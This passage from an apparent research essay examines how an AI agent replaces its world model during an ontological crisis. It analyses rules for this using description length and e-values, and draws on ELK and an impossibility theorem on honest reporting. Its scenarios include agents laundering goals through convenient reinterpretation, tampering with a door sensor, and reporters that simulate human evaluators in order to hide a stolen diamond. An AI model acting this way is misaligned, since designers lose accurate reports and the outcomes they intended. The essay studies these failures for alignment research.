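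The rule is weak because it compares the candidate only with the incumbent, and an incumbent in crisis is easy to beat. A stricter version would compare the candidate with the best model available. *Epistemic Integrity Theorem (EIT)*, another part of the *Axionic Agency* series, takes this approach. An agent may endorse a change to itself only if its predictive score afterwards is within a set tolerance of the best score it could already achieve. Any model the agent could easily build or retrieve counts as available, so the agent can't delete its good models and then claim that a bad one is the best it has. The one-cell model then fails if the tolerance is small and the five-cell model is available, which it should be, since the agent in the corridor only has to add a cell. In a harder case, such as the move from atoms to nuclei, nobody may know what the best available model is.

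### Harmless changes that the rule refuses

The improvement requirement also blocks changes that nobody would object to. Suppose the corridor agent works out its position by replaying every press since the start. After a million presses, each prediction takes a million steps. An obvious reformulation stores the current position and updates it after each press. The two versions give the same probability to every sequence of readings, so their log losses are equal however long the agent waits. The agent therefore has to keep the slow version unless the faster one is at least k bits shorter to state.

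De Blanc remarks that if two models have the same structure, there is no need to change from one to the other. That is true if only prediction matters, but an agent with limited time has a good reason to change. For example, Newton's and Lagrange's formulations of mechanics predict the same motion for a pendulum, but physicists switch between them because one is often far easier to work with.

Approximations do even worse under the rule. A model that loses only 0.01 bits more per reading than the incumbent is 10,000 bits behind after a million readings, and a description a few hundred bits shorter will not make up the difference. Yet it might still be the better model for planning if it runs a thousand times faster. The rule also blocks some changes that would make the agent safer, such as switching to an equivalent model whose parts its designers can inspect and understand.

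Counting speed in the score would allow faster reformulations, but it would also give the agent another way to justify a change it wants for other reasons. *Epistemic Integrity Theorem (EIT)* explicitly excludes computing cost and speed from the score. It allows faster reformulations through its tolerance instead, since a model that predicts equally well stays within the permitted distance of the best. But the tolerance also allows a convenient model that predicts equally well. A score based only on observations cannot distinguish the two cases, so a designer who relies on it has to refuse both or allow both.

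When two models predict equally well and take about the same number of bits to state, the agent keeps whichever it learned first. If it learned the convenient one first, the improvement requirement prevents it from switching to the honest one.

The agent can partly avoid the problem by keeping its goal in the incumbent model's terms and using the faster model only for calculation. It would translate each result back before judging it. This is easy in the running-record example because each recorded position corresponds to exactly one cell. When two models have the same structure, De Blanc requires the translation between them to preserve it, which usually leaves the agent little choice. The approach helps less with approximations, where several old states may correspond to one new state.

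### The argument in four premises

The argument for the improvement requirement is that a convenient reinterpretation cannot get past it. It needs four premises:

1. A change made only for convenience does not improve prediction.
2. A model that predicts better also settles what the old goal's terms refer to.
3. The scored observations bear on everything the goal is about.
4. The agent cannot raise the score except by predicting better.

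If premises 1 and 4 hold, an agent that wants a new model only because it makes the goal easy will fail the test, since the model won't predict better and the agent has no other way to raise its score. An agent with mixed motives could still pick the most convenient candidate if several predict better than the incumbent, or pick a good model and then translate the goal conveniently. It can do neither if premise 2 holds, because every passing candidate then fixes the same meaning for the goal. If premise 3 holds, the evidence bears on every part of the goal. If all four premises are true, what the agent would gain from a restatement doesn't affect which one it adopts.

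Premise 1 rests on the idea that how easy a model makes the agent's goal is unrelated to how accurate the model is, so most models picked for ease will predict badly. *Kernel Formal Properties* (McFadzean, 2025) builds this assumption into a test for goal laundering, McFadzean's term for redefining success as something easy. The test offers the agent two interpretations, one of which trivially satisfies the goal but makes the agent's predictions worse, and the agent passes if it rejects that one. But the one-cell corridor trivially satisfies the goal and predicts better than the incumbent. Premise 1 is therefore false as a general claim when models are compared with a badly mistaken incumbent, though it is much more plausible when they are compared with the best model the agent could build.

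Premise 2 draws on a common pattern in science, in which a better theory usually explains why the old one worked as well as it did and so identifies what the old terms were tracking. For example, nuclear physics explains why the diamond maximiser's type-6 tokens formed four bonds, and the explanation points to nuclei with six protons. McFadzean, who proposed the nearest published rule, rejects the premise. *Conditionalism and Goal Interpretation* (McFadzean, 2025) argues that models can predict equally well while dividing the world up differently inside, so predictive accuracy doesn't determine which structures in the model the goal is about. An agent's predictions can therefore stabilise without its goal ever acquiring a settled meaning.

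*Ontological Refinement and Semantic Transport* (McFadzean, 2025) therefore treats prediction as one condition among several. It requires a change of ontology to increase what the agent can express or predict, and to keep the old distinctions expressible. A separate set of constraints covers how meanings carry over, and one of them bans redefining terms so that the agent satisfies them vacuously. If premise 2 were true, that second set would be unnecessary. The corridor gives some reason to think it is needed, because the five-cell model's log loss is 2.28 bits per crossing whether the agent then takes cell 4 or cell 5 as its goal.

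Premise 3 holds for many ordinary goals. A weather model that is badly wrong about sunshine, for instance, will tend to predict temperatures badly too. The premise fails if what the goal concerns doesn't affect the scored readings. For example, when the anemometer jams, a model in which the air is always still predicts its readings perfectly.

Premise 4 gets some support from mathematics. With a strictly proper score and a fixed set of observations, an agent cannot improve its expected score by reporting probabilities it doesn't believe. But an agent that acts has some control over what it will observe. The corridor agent can stand at the left end and keep pressing left. Its readings are then as predictable as the sensor allows, and the four-cell and five-cell models make the same predictions about them.

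## How large an improvement is enough

According to premise 1, a change made only for convenience does not improve prediction. But even a useless model can predict a particular record better than the incumbent by luck, so the margin k must be large enough to make this rare. If the incumbent is true, the required size of k follows from a short argument.

### Luck against a true incumbent

Let P₀(D) be the probability that the incumbent gives to the record D, and P₁(D) the probability that the candidate gives to it. The candidate saves log₂ R bits, where R = P₁(D)/P₀(D), so it saves k bits or more exactly when R is at least 2ᵏ. If the incumbent is true, each record turns up with probability P₀(D), and the average value of R is

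Σ P₀(D) × P₁(D)/P₀(D) = Σ P₁(D) = 1.

*Markov's inequality* supplies the next step. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 2ᵏ at most one time in 2ᵏ, since otherwise those occasions alone would push the average above 1. The result is the *no-hypercompression inequality*:

P₀(the candidate saves k bits or more) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ.

Grünwald and Roos point out that the bound doesn't depend on the length of the record. It also holds for any candidate fixed before anyone sees the data. Bloem and de Rooij (2018), in *A tutorial on MDL hypothesis testing for graph analysis*, put the chance below one in a thousand for 10 bits and at about one in a million for 20. They also explain the bound by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ strings of n − k bits, so few records can have a description that is k bits shorter.

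Suppose the corridor actually has four cells, and the agent tests the five-cell model with the noisy sensor. The third press of each crossing multiplies R by 18 with probability 0.05, leaves it unchanged with probability 0.05, and divides it by 18 with probability 0.9. The average factor is 0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1, as the argument requires. The five-cell model can be 8.34 bits ahead after two crossings only if the sensor wrongly reads "neither" both times. The chance of that is 1 in 400, which is within the bound of 1 in 324.

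### An agent that searches

An agent that wants a convenient model can try many of them. If it tries N candidates, the chance that at least one saves k bits by luck is at most the sum of their separate chances, N × 2⁻ᵏ. To keep that chance at 1% with a million candidates, the margin must be

k = log₂(1,000,000/0.01) = 26.6 bits.

About 20 of those bits offset the search, and the other 6.6 set the error rate.

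Without the extra 20 bits, a chance match could let the agent adopt a convenient falsehood. Suppose the record includes 20 tosses of a fair coin, and the agent considers one candidate for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, each predicting its own sequence with certainty. One must be right, and it saves 20 bits. If the agent adds a convenient falsehood that loses 9 of those bits, the candidate still saves 11, enough to clear a 10-bit margin.

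Statisticians call multiplying by N the Bonferroni correction. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) relates it to description length: an event that takes C bits to describe is one of about 2ᶜ events that are at least as simple, so we should multiply its probability by 2ᶜ before judging whether it is surprising.

The same idea works for models. Suppose the designers fix a code in advance that gives every model M a name of L(M) bits, with no name forming the start of another. By the Kraft inequality, the sum of 2⁻ᴸ⁽ᴹ⁾ over all models is at most 1. If a candidate has to save L(M) + k bits on the data, the chance that any candidate succeeds by luck is at most

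Σ 2⁻⁽ᴸ⁽ᴹ⁾⁺ᵏ⁾ ≤ 2⁻ᵏ.

With a million names of equal length, each name takes 19.9 bits, and a k of 6.6 brings the total back to 26.6. If the names differ in length, the list of candidates can be infinite, and nobody has to count how many the agent has tried. Bloem and de Rooij use such a code to look for cliques, groups of nodes in a network that all link to one another. The code lists the members of a clique and then leaves out the links between them. An analyst can try every clique and keep the best without further correction, because the code's length already includes the list of members.

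The earlier form of the improvement requirement gives a weaker guarantee because it also counts the incumbent's length. Suppose the incumbent four-cell model takes 50 bits to state and the lazy one-cell model takes 15. The one-cell model then starts 35 bits ahead and clears a 10-bit margin before the agent takes any readings. One repair is to describe each candidate by how it differs from the incumbent, in a code the designers fix beforehand, and to leave the incumbent's length out of the comparison. The bound of 2⁻ᵏ then holds again.

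### Stopping when ahead

The agent can also check the score after every reading and propose the change when its favourite happens to be ahead. Ordinary significance tests are not valid under this kind of peeking. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes a trial of 50 patients that gives a p-value of 0.1 when the researchers had hoped for 0.05, so their boss pays for 30 more patients. Because that decision depended on the first result, neither pooling the data nor combining the two p-values in a standard way gives a valid answer.

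The ratio R doesn't have this weakness. It is an *e-value*, a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. An *e-process* is a running series of e-values in which the value when the observer stops also averages at most 1 under that hypothesis, provided that the decision to stop uses only data already seen. R updated after each reading is an e-process, though Chugg and colleagues warn that not every series of e-values is one.

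Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2020), in *Safe Testing*, explain e-values through gambling. A ticket costs one dollar and pays out the e-value in dollars, so if the hypothesis is true, buyers don't expect to profit. Now imagine a gambler who starts with a dollar and reinvests everything after each reading. No rule for when to leave can make these bets profitable on average. If the gambler decides to leave on first reaching 2ᵏ dollars, the average payout is still at most 1, and Markov's inequality applies to it. This gives *Ville's inequality*:

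P₀(the candidate is ever k bits ahead) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ.

In the four-cell corridor, the chance that the five-cell model is ever 8.34 bits ahead is exactly 1 in 324, however long the agent waits. Waiting raises this chance only slightly, from 1 in 400.

An agent that tries many models and chooses when to stop could report a result that was only lucky. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives the example of two gamblers who bet on a fair coin, one on heads and one on tails. After one toss, one of them is certain to have doubled their money, so reporting only the better result breaks the guarantee. Splitting one dollar between the two bets preserves it. The code for models splits the dollar in the same way, with a share of 2⁻ᴸ⁽ᴹ⁾ on each model M. If any model is ever L(M) + k bits ahead, its share alone is worth 2ᵏ dollars, and by Ville's inequality the chance of that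 is at most 2⁻ᵏ. So a single margin covers an agent that tries as many models as it likes and stops when it likes.

The guarantee fails if the agent can choose the code after seeing the data, because it can then give its preferred model a one-bit name. Letting the agent choose the language has a similar effect. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* roughly estimates that switching between practical programming languages can change description lengths by 10,000 to 100,000 bits, which makes a margin of 26.6 bits meaningless.

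Adjusting a model's parameters to fit data already observed is a milder form of the same mistake. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* reports a simulation by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt that compared two laws of perception, Fechner's and Stevens', each with two adjustable parameters. They generated samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens' law fitted better in 67% of the samples, although it was the wrong one.

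Some standard description lengths also fail when the agent chooses when to stop. Polson and colleagues show this for normalised maximum likelihood, a code that minimises the worst-case extra length compared with the best-fitting parameters. Its predictions depend on the record's final length. After one tail, it gives a second tail probability 0.800 if there will be two tosses in total and 0.785 if there will be seven. A code that predicts each reading only from earlier ones avoids this problem.

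These precautions require few observations when the models clearly disagree. If the corridor has five cells, the five-cell model gains an average of 3.54 bits per crossing, so it saves 26.6 bits in about eight crossings. Subtler differences take more observations to detect. Polson and colleagues simulated a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, and it took an average of 103.5 tosses to reach odds of 100 to 1 against a fair coin.

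### Evidence against the incumbent is not evidence for the candidate

So when the incumbent is true, premise 1 holds with a small, known error rate. A candidate that clears the margin gives the agent a good reason to reject the incumbent, but doesn't settle whether the agent should adopt the candidate.

Chugg and colleagues illustrate the difference with the file-compression program zip. Ryabko and Monarev found in 2005 that zip could substantially compress the output of standard random number generators. If zip shortens a string of 1,000 bits to 900, that is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the bits were fair coin tosses, since the chance of this is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. By the correspondence between codes and probabilities, zip also defines a distribution over strings, which gives this string 2¹⁰⁰ times the probability that fair coin tosses would. Yet nobody should conclude that the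 generator works the way zip does. Chugg and colleagues argue that a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis under test, and supports the alternative only in special cases, where the alternative is a serious hypothesis about the world.

The improvement requirement treats rejecting the incumbent and adopting the candidate as one decision, which lets an agent combine a real discovery with a convenient error. Suppose the diamond maximiser replaces its type-6 tokens with nuclei, and the best nuclear model saves 100 bits on its experiments. A second candidate has the same nuclei but treats all solid carbon as one substance, in which every atom bonds to four others, so a heap of graphite counts as diamond. This model predicts graphite's hardness and electrical conductivity badly, which reduces its saving by 60 bits. The remaining 40 bits still exceed a margin of 26.6.

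Bloem and de Rooij face a similar problem with cliques, because a code that uses a clique might be shorter than the original model's only because it stores the rest of the network more efficiently. They therefore use the original model for everything outside the clique, so that any saving must come from the clique itself. The diamond maximiser could likewise test its two changes one at a time. The change to nuclei would save 100 bits and pass. Merging graphite with diamond would then add 60 bits and fail. This method works when a candidate divides into separate changes, but a completely new theory may not.

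### When the incumbent is false

The 2⁻ᵏ bound also depends on the incumbent model being true, which is rarely realistic. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* notes that models of speech and spam email are successful even though they are evidently wrong. An agent in an ontological crisis has also already stopped believing its incumbent model.

Against a false incumbent, a candidate doesn't need luck. Let Q be the true distribution of the readings. Polson and colleagues show that, for independent readings, the average saving per reading settles at

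D(Q‖P₀) − D(Q‖P₁),

the incumbent's KL divergence from the truth minus the candidate's. This is positive whenever the candidate is less wrong than the incumbent, and the total saving then grows in proportion to the data. The table gives the average savings over the four-cell incumbent when the corridor really has five cells, leaving description lengths aside.

| Crossings | Five-cell model saves (bits) | One-cell model saves (bits) | Gap (bits) |
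|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.4 | 9.8 | 25.6 |
| 30 | 106.3 | 29.5 | 76.8 |
| 100 | 354.4 | 98.4 | 256.0 |

The lazy one-cell model gains almost a bit per crossing, so raising the margin to 1,000 bits would exclude it for only about 1,000 crossings. The designers could instead make the margin grow with the data. One bit per crossing would be just enough to exclude the one-cell model, which gains 0.98. But it would also permanently exclude any honest model whose real advantage was less than that, and the designers can't know the right rate before they know how wrong the incumbent is.

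### Staying close to the best known model

The last column of the table supports comparing candidates with the best known model, as McFadzean's tolerance does. Under such a *near-best rule*, a candidate's log loss on the record must be within t bits of the lowest. The rule therefore limits what Grünwald and Roos call *regret*, the shortfall from the best model in hindsight.

The tolerance t can't be zero, because a false model will sometimes beat the true one by luck. If one of N known models is true, the chance that any rival beats it by t bits or more is at most N × 2⁻ᵗ. So with a million models and a 1% error rate, t is again 26.6 bits. The one-cell model falls further behind than that after ten or eleven crossings. In the diamond example, the candidate that merges graphite with diamond is 60 bits behind the best model, so it fails too.

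On its own, the near-best rule is too lenient at the start, because all models are tied before the first reading. It works better combined with the improvement requirement, so that a candidate must beat the incumbent by k bits and also be within t bits of the best model. By the time the one-cell model is 26.6 bits ahead of the four-cell model, it is about 69 bits behind the five-cell model, so it would be very unlikely to satisfy both rules.

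The near-best rule takes more computation and memory. The agent has to keep its whole record and score every known model on it, including models it gave up long ago. A million models and a million readings would require 10¹² predictions.

Both rules can also be slow to favour a better model after the world changes. Suppose builders add a fifth cell after the agent has made 1,000 crossings of a four-cell corridor. The five-cell model's total score is then about 3,540 bits worse than the four-cell model's, and it needs roughly another 1,000 crossings to make up the difference. Grünwald and Roos describe a remedy, the *switch distribution*, which also allows a change from one model to another partway through the record. The model "four cells until crossing 1,000, then five" has none of that deficit, and specifying when the switch happens takes only about 20 bits.

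A more serious drawback is that the near-best rule is only as strict as the best model the agent knows. The improvement requirement gives an agent that wants a convenient model a reason to search too much, and penalizing names corrects for that. The near-best rule instead gives the agent a reason to search too little, because every good model it finds makes its favourite look worse. No penalty in bits can make up for a model that nobody has proposed, so the designers would have to make sure that someone with no stake in the goal keeps looking for good models.

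## Why the score does not see how the goal is translated

The improvement requirement scores only the model. It compares L(M₁) + L(D | M₁) with L(M₀) + L(D | M₀), and the translation φ appears in neither sum. But the agent ranks its plans by U(φ(s)), which depends on φ as much as on the model. Once the candidate model meets the requirement, the agent can pair it with any φ, so better prediction does not settle what the old goal's terms refer to, contrary to premise 2.

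In the corridor, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to translate the five new cells into the four old ones. Under 81 of them, the right end is the only goal. Another translation maps cell 1 to old cell 1 and the other four cells to old cell 4, so cells 2, 3 and 4 also count as the goal. If each step costs 0.1, an agent at the left end can then get 0.9 by stepping to cell 2, instead of 0.6 by walking to cell 5. All 1,024 translations use the same five-cell model, so they have the same expected log loss of 2.28 bits per crossing.

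The models predict readings given the agent's actions, so the score on any particular record is the same for every φ. The choice of φ does affect which readings the agent collects later, by changing where the agent goes.

As expected from premise 2, the five-cell model does explain why the old model succeeded. The corridor has a wall at each end, and the sensor detects the walls. This explanation suggests cell 5. The agent could use it to choose φ, but the improvement requirement doesn't make the agent do that.

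### A real gain that carries a change of meaning

Suppose the agent proposes together that the corridor has five cells and that its designers meant any cell beyond the left end. The first claim is true and saves an average of 35.4 bits over ten crossings. The second doesn't affect the predictions, so the combined proposal also saves 35.4 bits. This is *bundling*, in which an unrelated change of meaning passes the test because it is proposed with a claim that improves prediction.

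A short result in *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults* (2013) shows why bundling works. Evidence e confirms a hypothesis h if p(e | h) > p(e). Now add a claim r that makes no difference to the probability of e once we assume h. Then

p(e | h and r) = p(e | h) > p(e),

so the evidence confirms the combination too. It doesn't follow that the evidence confirms r. Suppose the agent initially gives the five-cell corridor a probability of 1%, and independently gives a probability of 10% to the claim about its designers. The package starts at 0.1%. After about four crossings, the five-cell corridor might reach 99%, which takes the package to 9.9%. The package is now 99 times as probable as before, but the claim about the designers is still at 10%.

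One check is to remove the change of meaning and see whether the predictive gain remains. Suppose the diamond maximiser adopts a nuclear model that saves 100 bits and predicts graphite and diamond equally well, but its φ maps the atoms of both to type-6 tokens with four bonds, so graphite counts as diamond. If φ stops mapping graphite this way, the model still saves 100 bits. The data therefore don't support counting graphite as diamond.

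The correct translation contributes no bits either, so the check can show only that a change of meaning is unsupported, and the agent still needs a default meaning to return to. When the old terms survive in the new model, the agent can default to what the term meant before. In an ontological crisis, φ is supposed to work out what the term meant before in the new model's terms, so that meaning isn't available as a default for checking φ.

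Even renumbering a model's cells can hide a change in the goal's meaning. If the five-cell model numbers its cells from right to left and the agent keeps the rule "cell 4 is the goal", the goal moves to the cell next to the left end. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, work out which recodings preserve meaning when a model's coordinates fall into blocks and one human concept is computed from each block. A reversible recoding inside each block, followed by a rearrangement of the coordinates, preserves every such system of concepts, and no broader class of recodings is safe in all cases. For example, a model of two switches might replace the first switch's position with whether the two switches differ. This loses no information, but finding the first switch's position now requires both coordinates.

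The guarantee assumes that somebody updates the correspondence between blocks and concepts along with the recoding. Renumbering the corridor is harmless if the agent also renumbers its goal, but the predictive score is the same whether or not it does.

### Scoring the translation as well

If the predictive score does not determine φ, perhaps φ should have its own score. De Blanc proposed one in the paper that introduced the corridor. His φ has to ignore labels, preserve the structure of identical models, and treat nearly identical models in nearly the same way. He bases the last requirement on the idea that two models of the same reality should resemble it, and so resemble each other.

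His φ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states, so it can represent uncertainty about which old state a new one corresponds to. In the corridor, φ is a matrix with four rows and five columns. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it might correspond to. A second matrix maps old states to new ones. He writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.

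The aim is for each model to be able to simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. The answer should match what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. Each state should also produce the same sensor reading as its translation. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the old and new transition matrices for action x, and A₀ and A₁ the matrices of sensor probabilities. De Blanc's method looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

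Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where D adds up the KL divergences between matching columns. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra matrix in each sensor term, which makes the dimensions disagree. The terms above follow the paper's text.)

De Blanc ran a hill-climbing program on the corridor, starting from random matrices and making small changes until none helped. In the best of ten runs, φ divided the new cells among the old ones as follows.

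| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For example, in the new model, a step right from cell 2 leads to cell 3. The simulation translates new cell 2 as old cell 2 and steps right to old cell 3. The best φ⁻¹ then maps old cell 3 to new cell 3, the correct cell, with probability only 0.283, and to new cell 4 with probability 0.715. This step adds log₂(1/0.283) = 1.82 bits to the total. No translation can remove all such errors, because the corridors differ in length.

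The method translates the original goal well. Its utilities are in the bottom row of the table, where only the right end counts. The method also rejects the translation that counts the middle cells as the right end. A middle cell produces the reading "neither" and old cell 4 produces "right end", so the KL divergence is infinite with a perfect sensor. With the noisy sensor from earlier sections, it is 3.54 bits for each wrongly translated cell, or 10.6 bits for all three.

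However, those 10.6 bits are a fixed penalty, while the savings from better prediction grow with every crossing. If the designers added the sensor terms to the description length, a five-cell model with the convenient φ would offset the penalty in three crossings. The translation therefore needs its own test, in which the agent first fixes the model and then must use the φ with the lowest total.

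Even then, some freedom remains in the translation where cells share the same sensor readings. The sensor terms are zero for any φ that sends the three middle cells to old cells 2 and 3, in any proportions, so only the transition terms can distinguish between such translations. Suppose the goal had been to stand in old cell 2. The second row of the table then gives new cell 2 a utility of 1 and new cell 3 a utility of 0.503. Old cell 2 was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end, and in the longer corridor those descriptions fit cells 2 and 3 respectively. Partial credit for cell 3 is a reasonable compromise, but it comes from the shape of the corridor, not from anything the designers said. If they meant "two steps from the right end", cell 3 is the correct cell, but the method gives cell 2 the higher utility.

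The program found several local optima, meaning translations that no small change could improve. De Blanc reports only the best, but an agent that runs its own search could also stop at a convenient one. Designers could require it to keep the translation with the lowest total from a fixed number of runs, though de Blanc notes that the method is computationally intractable for large ontologies.

### Translations that pass and are still wrong

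Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks now routinely score translations. To test whether a network implements a simpler algorithm, they look for a map from the network's internal state to the algorithm's variables. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) scores such maps by their abstraction error. The error is zero if changing the detailed model and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then changing the simpler one. This is close to de Blanc's simulation test, and recent results show how far we can trust it.

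With no limit on the map, the test is empty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some map makes any algorithm match any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Every layer of the network preserves all the information in the input.
- Every layer can still lead to any output.
- The network's layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
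- The network solves the task.

The proof shows only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. But the researchers also trained maps on language models with random weights, which had no ability to work out which of two named people receives something. The maps still predicted with 100% accuracy how the output would change when the researchers replaced part of the network's state. A sufficiently flexible φ can therefore supply the structure that it is supposed to find.

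Restricting φ to simple maps helps, but not enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers linear maps, which can only stretch, rotate and combine directions in the network's state. For example, one direction might separate sentences about men from sentences about women, while an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can join the two, so that the network appears to use the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", which no competent model of English does. The paper proves that such a map exists whenever the two directions separate the cases clearly enough, and reports one found in the language model Pythia-1b.

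Sutter and colleagues also tested a second, less contrived case. A plausible algorithm for adding two-digit numbers records whether to carry a one, and a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation appeared to locate this record in Llama-3.1-8B. When they deleted that part of the network's state, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random parts of the same size left it at 99.12% on average. The network evidently didn't need the supposed record to add, though they caution that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

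This applies the removal check again, now to the part of the model that φ points to. It catches a translation that relies on something the model doesn't use. It wouldn't catch the convenient translation in the corridor, because that φ points to cells 2, 3 and 4, and the five-cell model predicts badly without them.

### One predictor and two reporters

Designers could also test φ on examples whose answers they know. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, examines this idea using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes recent footage from the vault's camera and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Because some actions could make the footage misleading, the designers add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such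 as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The predictor corresponds to the new model, the humans' picture of the vault to the old ontology, and the reporter to φ. The designers train the reporter on cases simple enough for humans to be sure of the answer. At least two possible reporters would get a perfect score in training. The *direct translator* works out what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond and states it in human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, to work out what a human would conclude from them.

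| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | diamond | still there | still there |
| A thief takes it in plain view | empty pedestal | gone | gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture undetectably | diamond | gone | still there |

Training includes cases like those in the first two rows, where the reporters agree. It can't include cases like the third, because the humans who label the data would get them wrong. The predictor forecasts the video correctly in all three rows, so its accuracy gives no reason to prefer either reporter. If the humans make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator even matches the labels better, because it reproduces those mistakes.

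De Blanc's sensor terms can make this worse. Suppose the humans' old model has no state for a faked picture, so "diamond gone" always predicts an empty pedestal. If the camera is perfect, translating the third case as "diamond gone" then incurs a penalty of infinitely many bits, while translating it as "diamond still there" incurs none. The transition terms penalize the wrong translation only if some action would expose the fake. Matching the old model's readings kept the middle cells from counting as the right end, but in the vault it favors the translation that treats a faked picture as a real diamond, as the old model would.

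Christiano and colleagues also consider a proposal very close to the improvement requirement. Humans would search through possible changes to their own world model, adopt whichever predicts best, and use the improved model to label harder cases. The hope is that the search would add, say, the physics of transistors but leave "diamond" and "robber" with their old meanings. They object that the best-predicting model might no longer contain those concepts. People who adopted it could predict the video but couldn't say how to label anything else. This directly challenges premise 2, since the model has passed the strictest possible predictive test.

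They don't think the problem is hopeless. Someone inspecting the new model might find the right correspondence obvious on seeing it, as with a correct decipherment. But they want a procedure for recognising it in any model, and they don't have one. Their method is also deliberately pessimistic, rejecting any proposal for which they can describe one plausible case of failure. The example therefore shows that training could produce the human simulator, but not how likely that is.

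### What the impossibility theorem covers

Friedl and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. They call an agent robustly capable under a set of conditions if it acts optimally under each of them. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- Training rewards the agent for giving the answer that an evaluator thinks most likely.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions, but does make some under at least one other condition.
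- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable under the training conditions, so it might produce any of them.
- The agent's world model contains the same variables as the true one, each question refers unambiguously to one of them, and the agent is right about what it observes.

An honest agent gives the answer it considers most probable. Training may instead produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

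The proof compares two goals. One rewards the answer that is most likely to be true given the agent's information, and the other rewards agreement with the evaluator. The evaluator is always right under the training conditions, so the same behaviour is optimal for both goals. An agent that pursues agreement under all conditions therefore performs perfectly in training, and an indifferent strategy might produce it. When the evaluator errs, this agent repeats the error. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator, so the dishonest outcome is certain.

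A proper scoring rule would not solve this problem. Friedl and colleagues point out that such rules reward honesty only when someone compares the forecast with what happened. Nobody can make that comparison when a faked picture hides what happened to the diamond. The designers need an agent that stays honest where it receives no score.

The improvement requirement gives no feedback on φ, so the 1,024 translations of the corridor tie regardless of the theorem. The theorem matters mainly if designers try to break the tie with labelled examples, because even perfect labels in the cases they can check don't guarantee the right φ in the cases they can't.

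The theorem shows only that training may go wrong, not how likely that is, so honest agents could still be the usual result. It also doesn't cover ontological crises. Friedl and colleagues assume a shared set of variables, which deliberately sets aside the possibility that "diamond" corresponds to nothing in the agent's model, and they doubt whether honesty about such a variable has a clear definition. The corridor agent faces that harder problem, which the theorem neither solves nor proves insoluble. The theorem also doesn't rule out a training strategy that isn't indifferent, such as one that favors simpler reporters or takes into account how a reporter arrives at its answers.

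## Models that predict equally well and mean different things

An agent can change the model, as well as the translation, without affecting the score. Two models are *predictively equivalent* if they assign the same probability to every sequence of the chosen observables. Data about those observables can never distinguish the two models, but one may imply that the agent has met its goal while the other implies that it hasn't.

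### Two sensors and a door

Suppose two sensors each report once a day whether a door is locked, and the agent's goal is for the door to be locked. In model A, the state of the door is a hidden fact Z. The door is locked with even odds each day, and each sensor independently misreports it with probability 0.1. Both sensors show "locked" if the door is locked and both are right, or if it is unlocked and both are wrong. The probability of this is

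0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41.

Model B's basic variable is the first sensor's reading, and the model has no variable for the door. The first reading is "locked" with probability 0.5, and the second differs from it with probability 0.18. Both sensors then show "locked" with probability 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. This matches Model A, as do the probabilities of the other three outcomes.

| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Probability in both models | Model A: chance the door is locked | Model B: goal met? |
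|---|---|---|---|---|
| locked | locked | 0.41 | 0.99 | yes |
| locked | unlocked | 0.09 | 0.50 | yes |
| unlocked | locked | 0.09 | 0.50 | no |
| unlocked | unlocked | 0.41 | 0.01 | no |

The expected log loss is 1.68 bits per day under either model. Both treat the days as independent, so their losses are equal on every possible record.

The last column assumes that an agent with model B takes "sensor 1 shows locked" as its goal, since the model doesn't include the door. That goal differs from "the door is locked" on 10% of days, and the sensors disagree on nine in ten of those days. Suppose going over to lock the door lowers an agent's utility by 0.1. If sensor 1 shows "locked" and sensor 2 shows "unlocked", an agent with model A expects a utility of 0.5 if it stays put and 0.9 if it goes. An agent with model B counts its goal as already met. When sensor 1 shows "unlocked", it can meet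 its goal by tampering with the sensor.

These two models belong to a larger family. Let sensor 1 misreport some hidden fact with probability a, and sensor 2 with probability b. The sensors then disagree with probability

(1 − (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b))/2,

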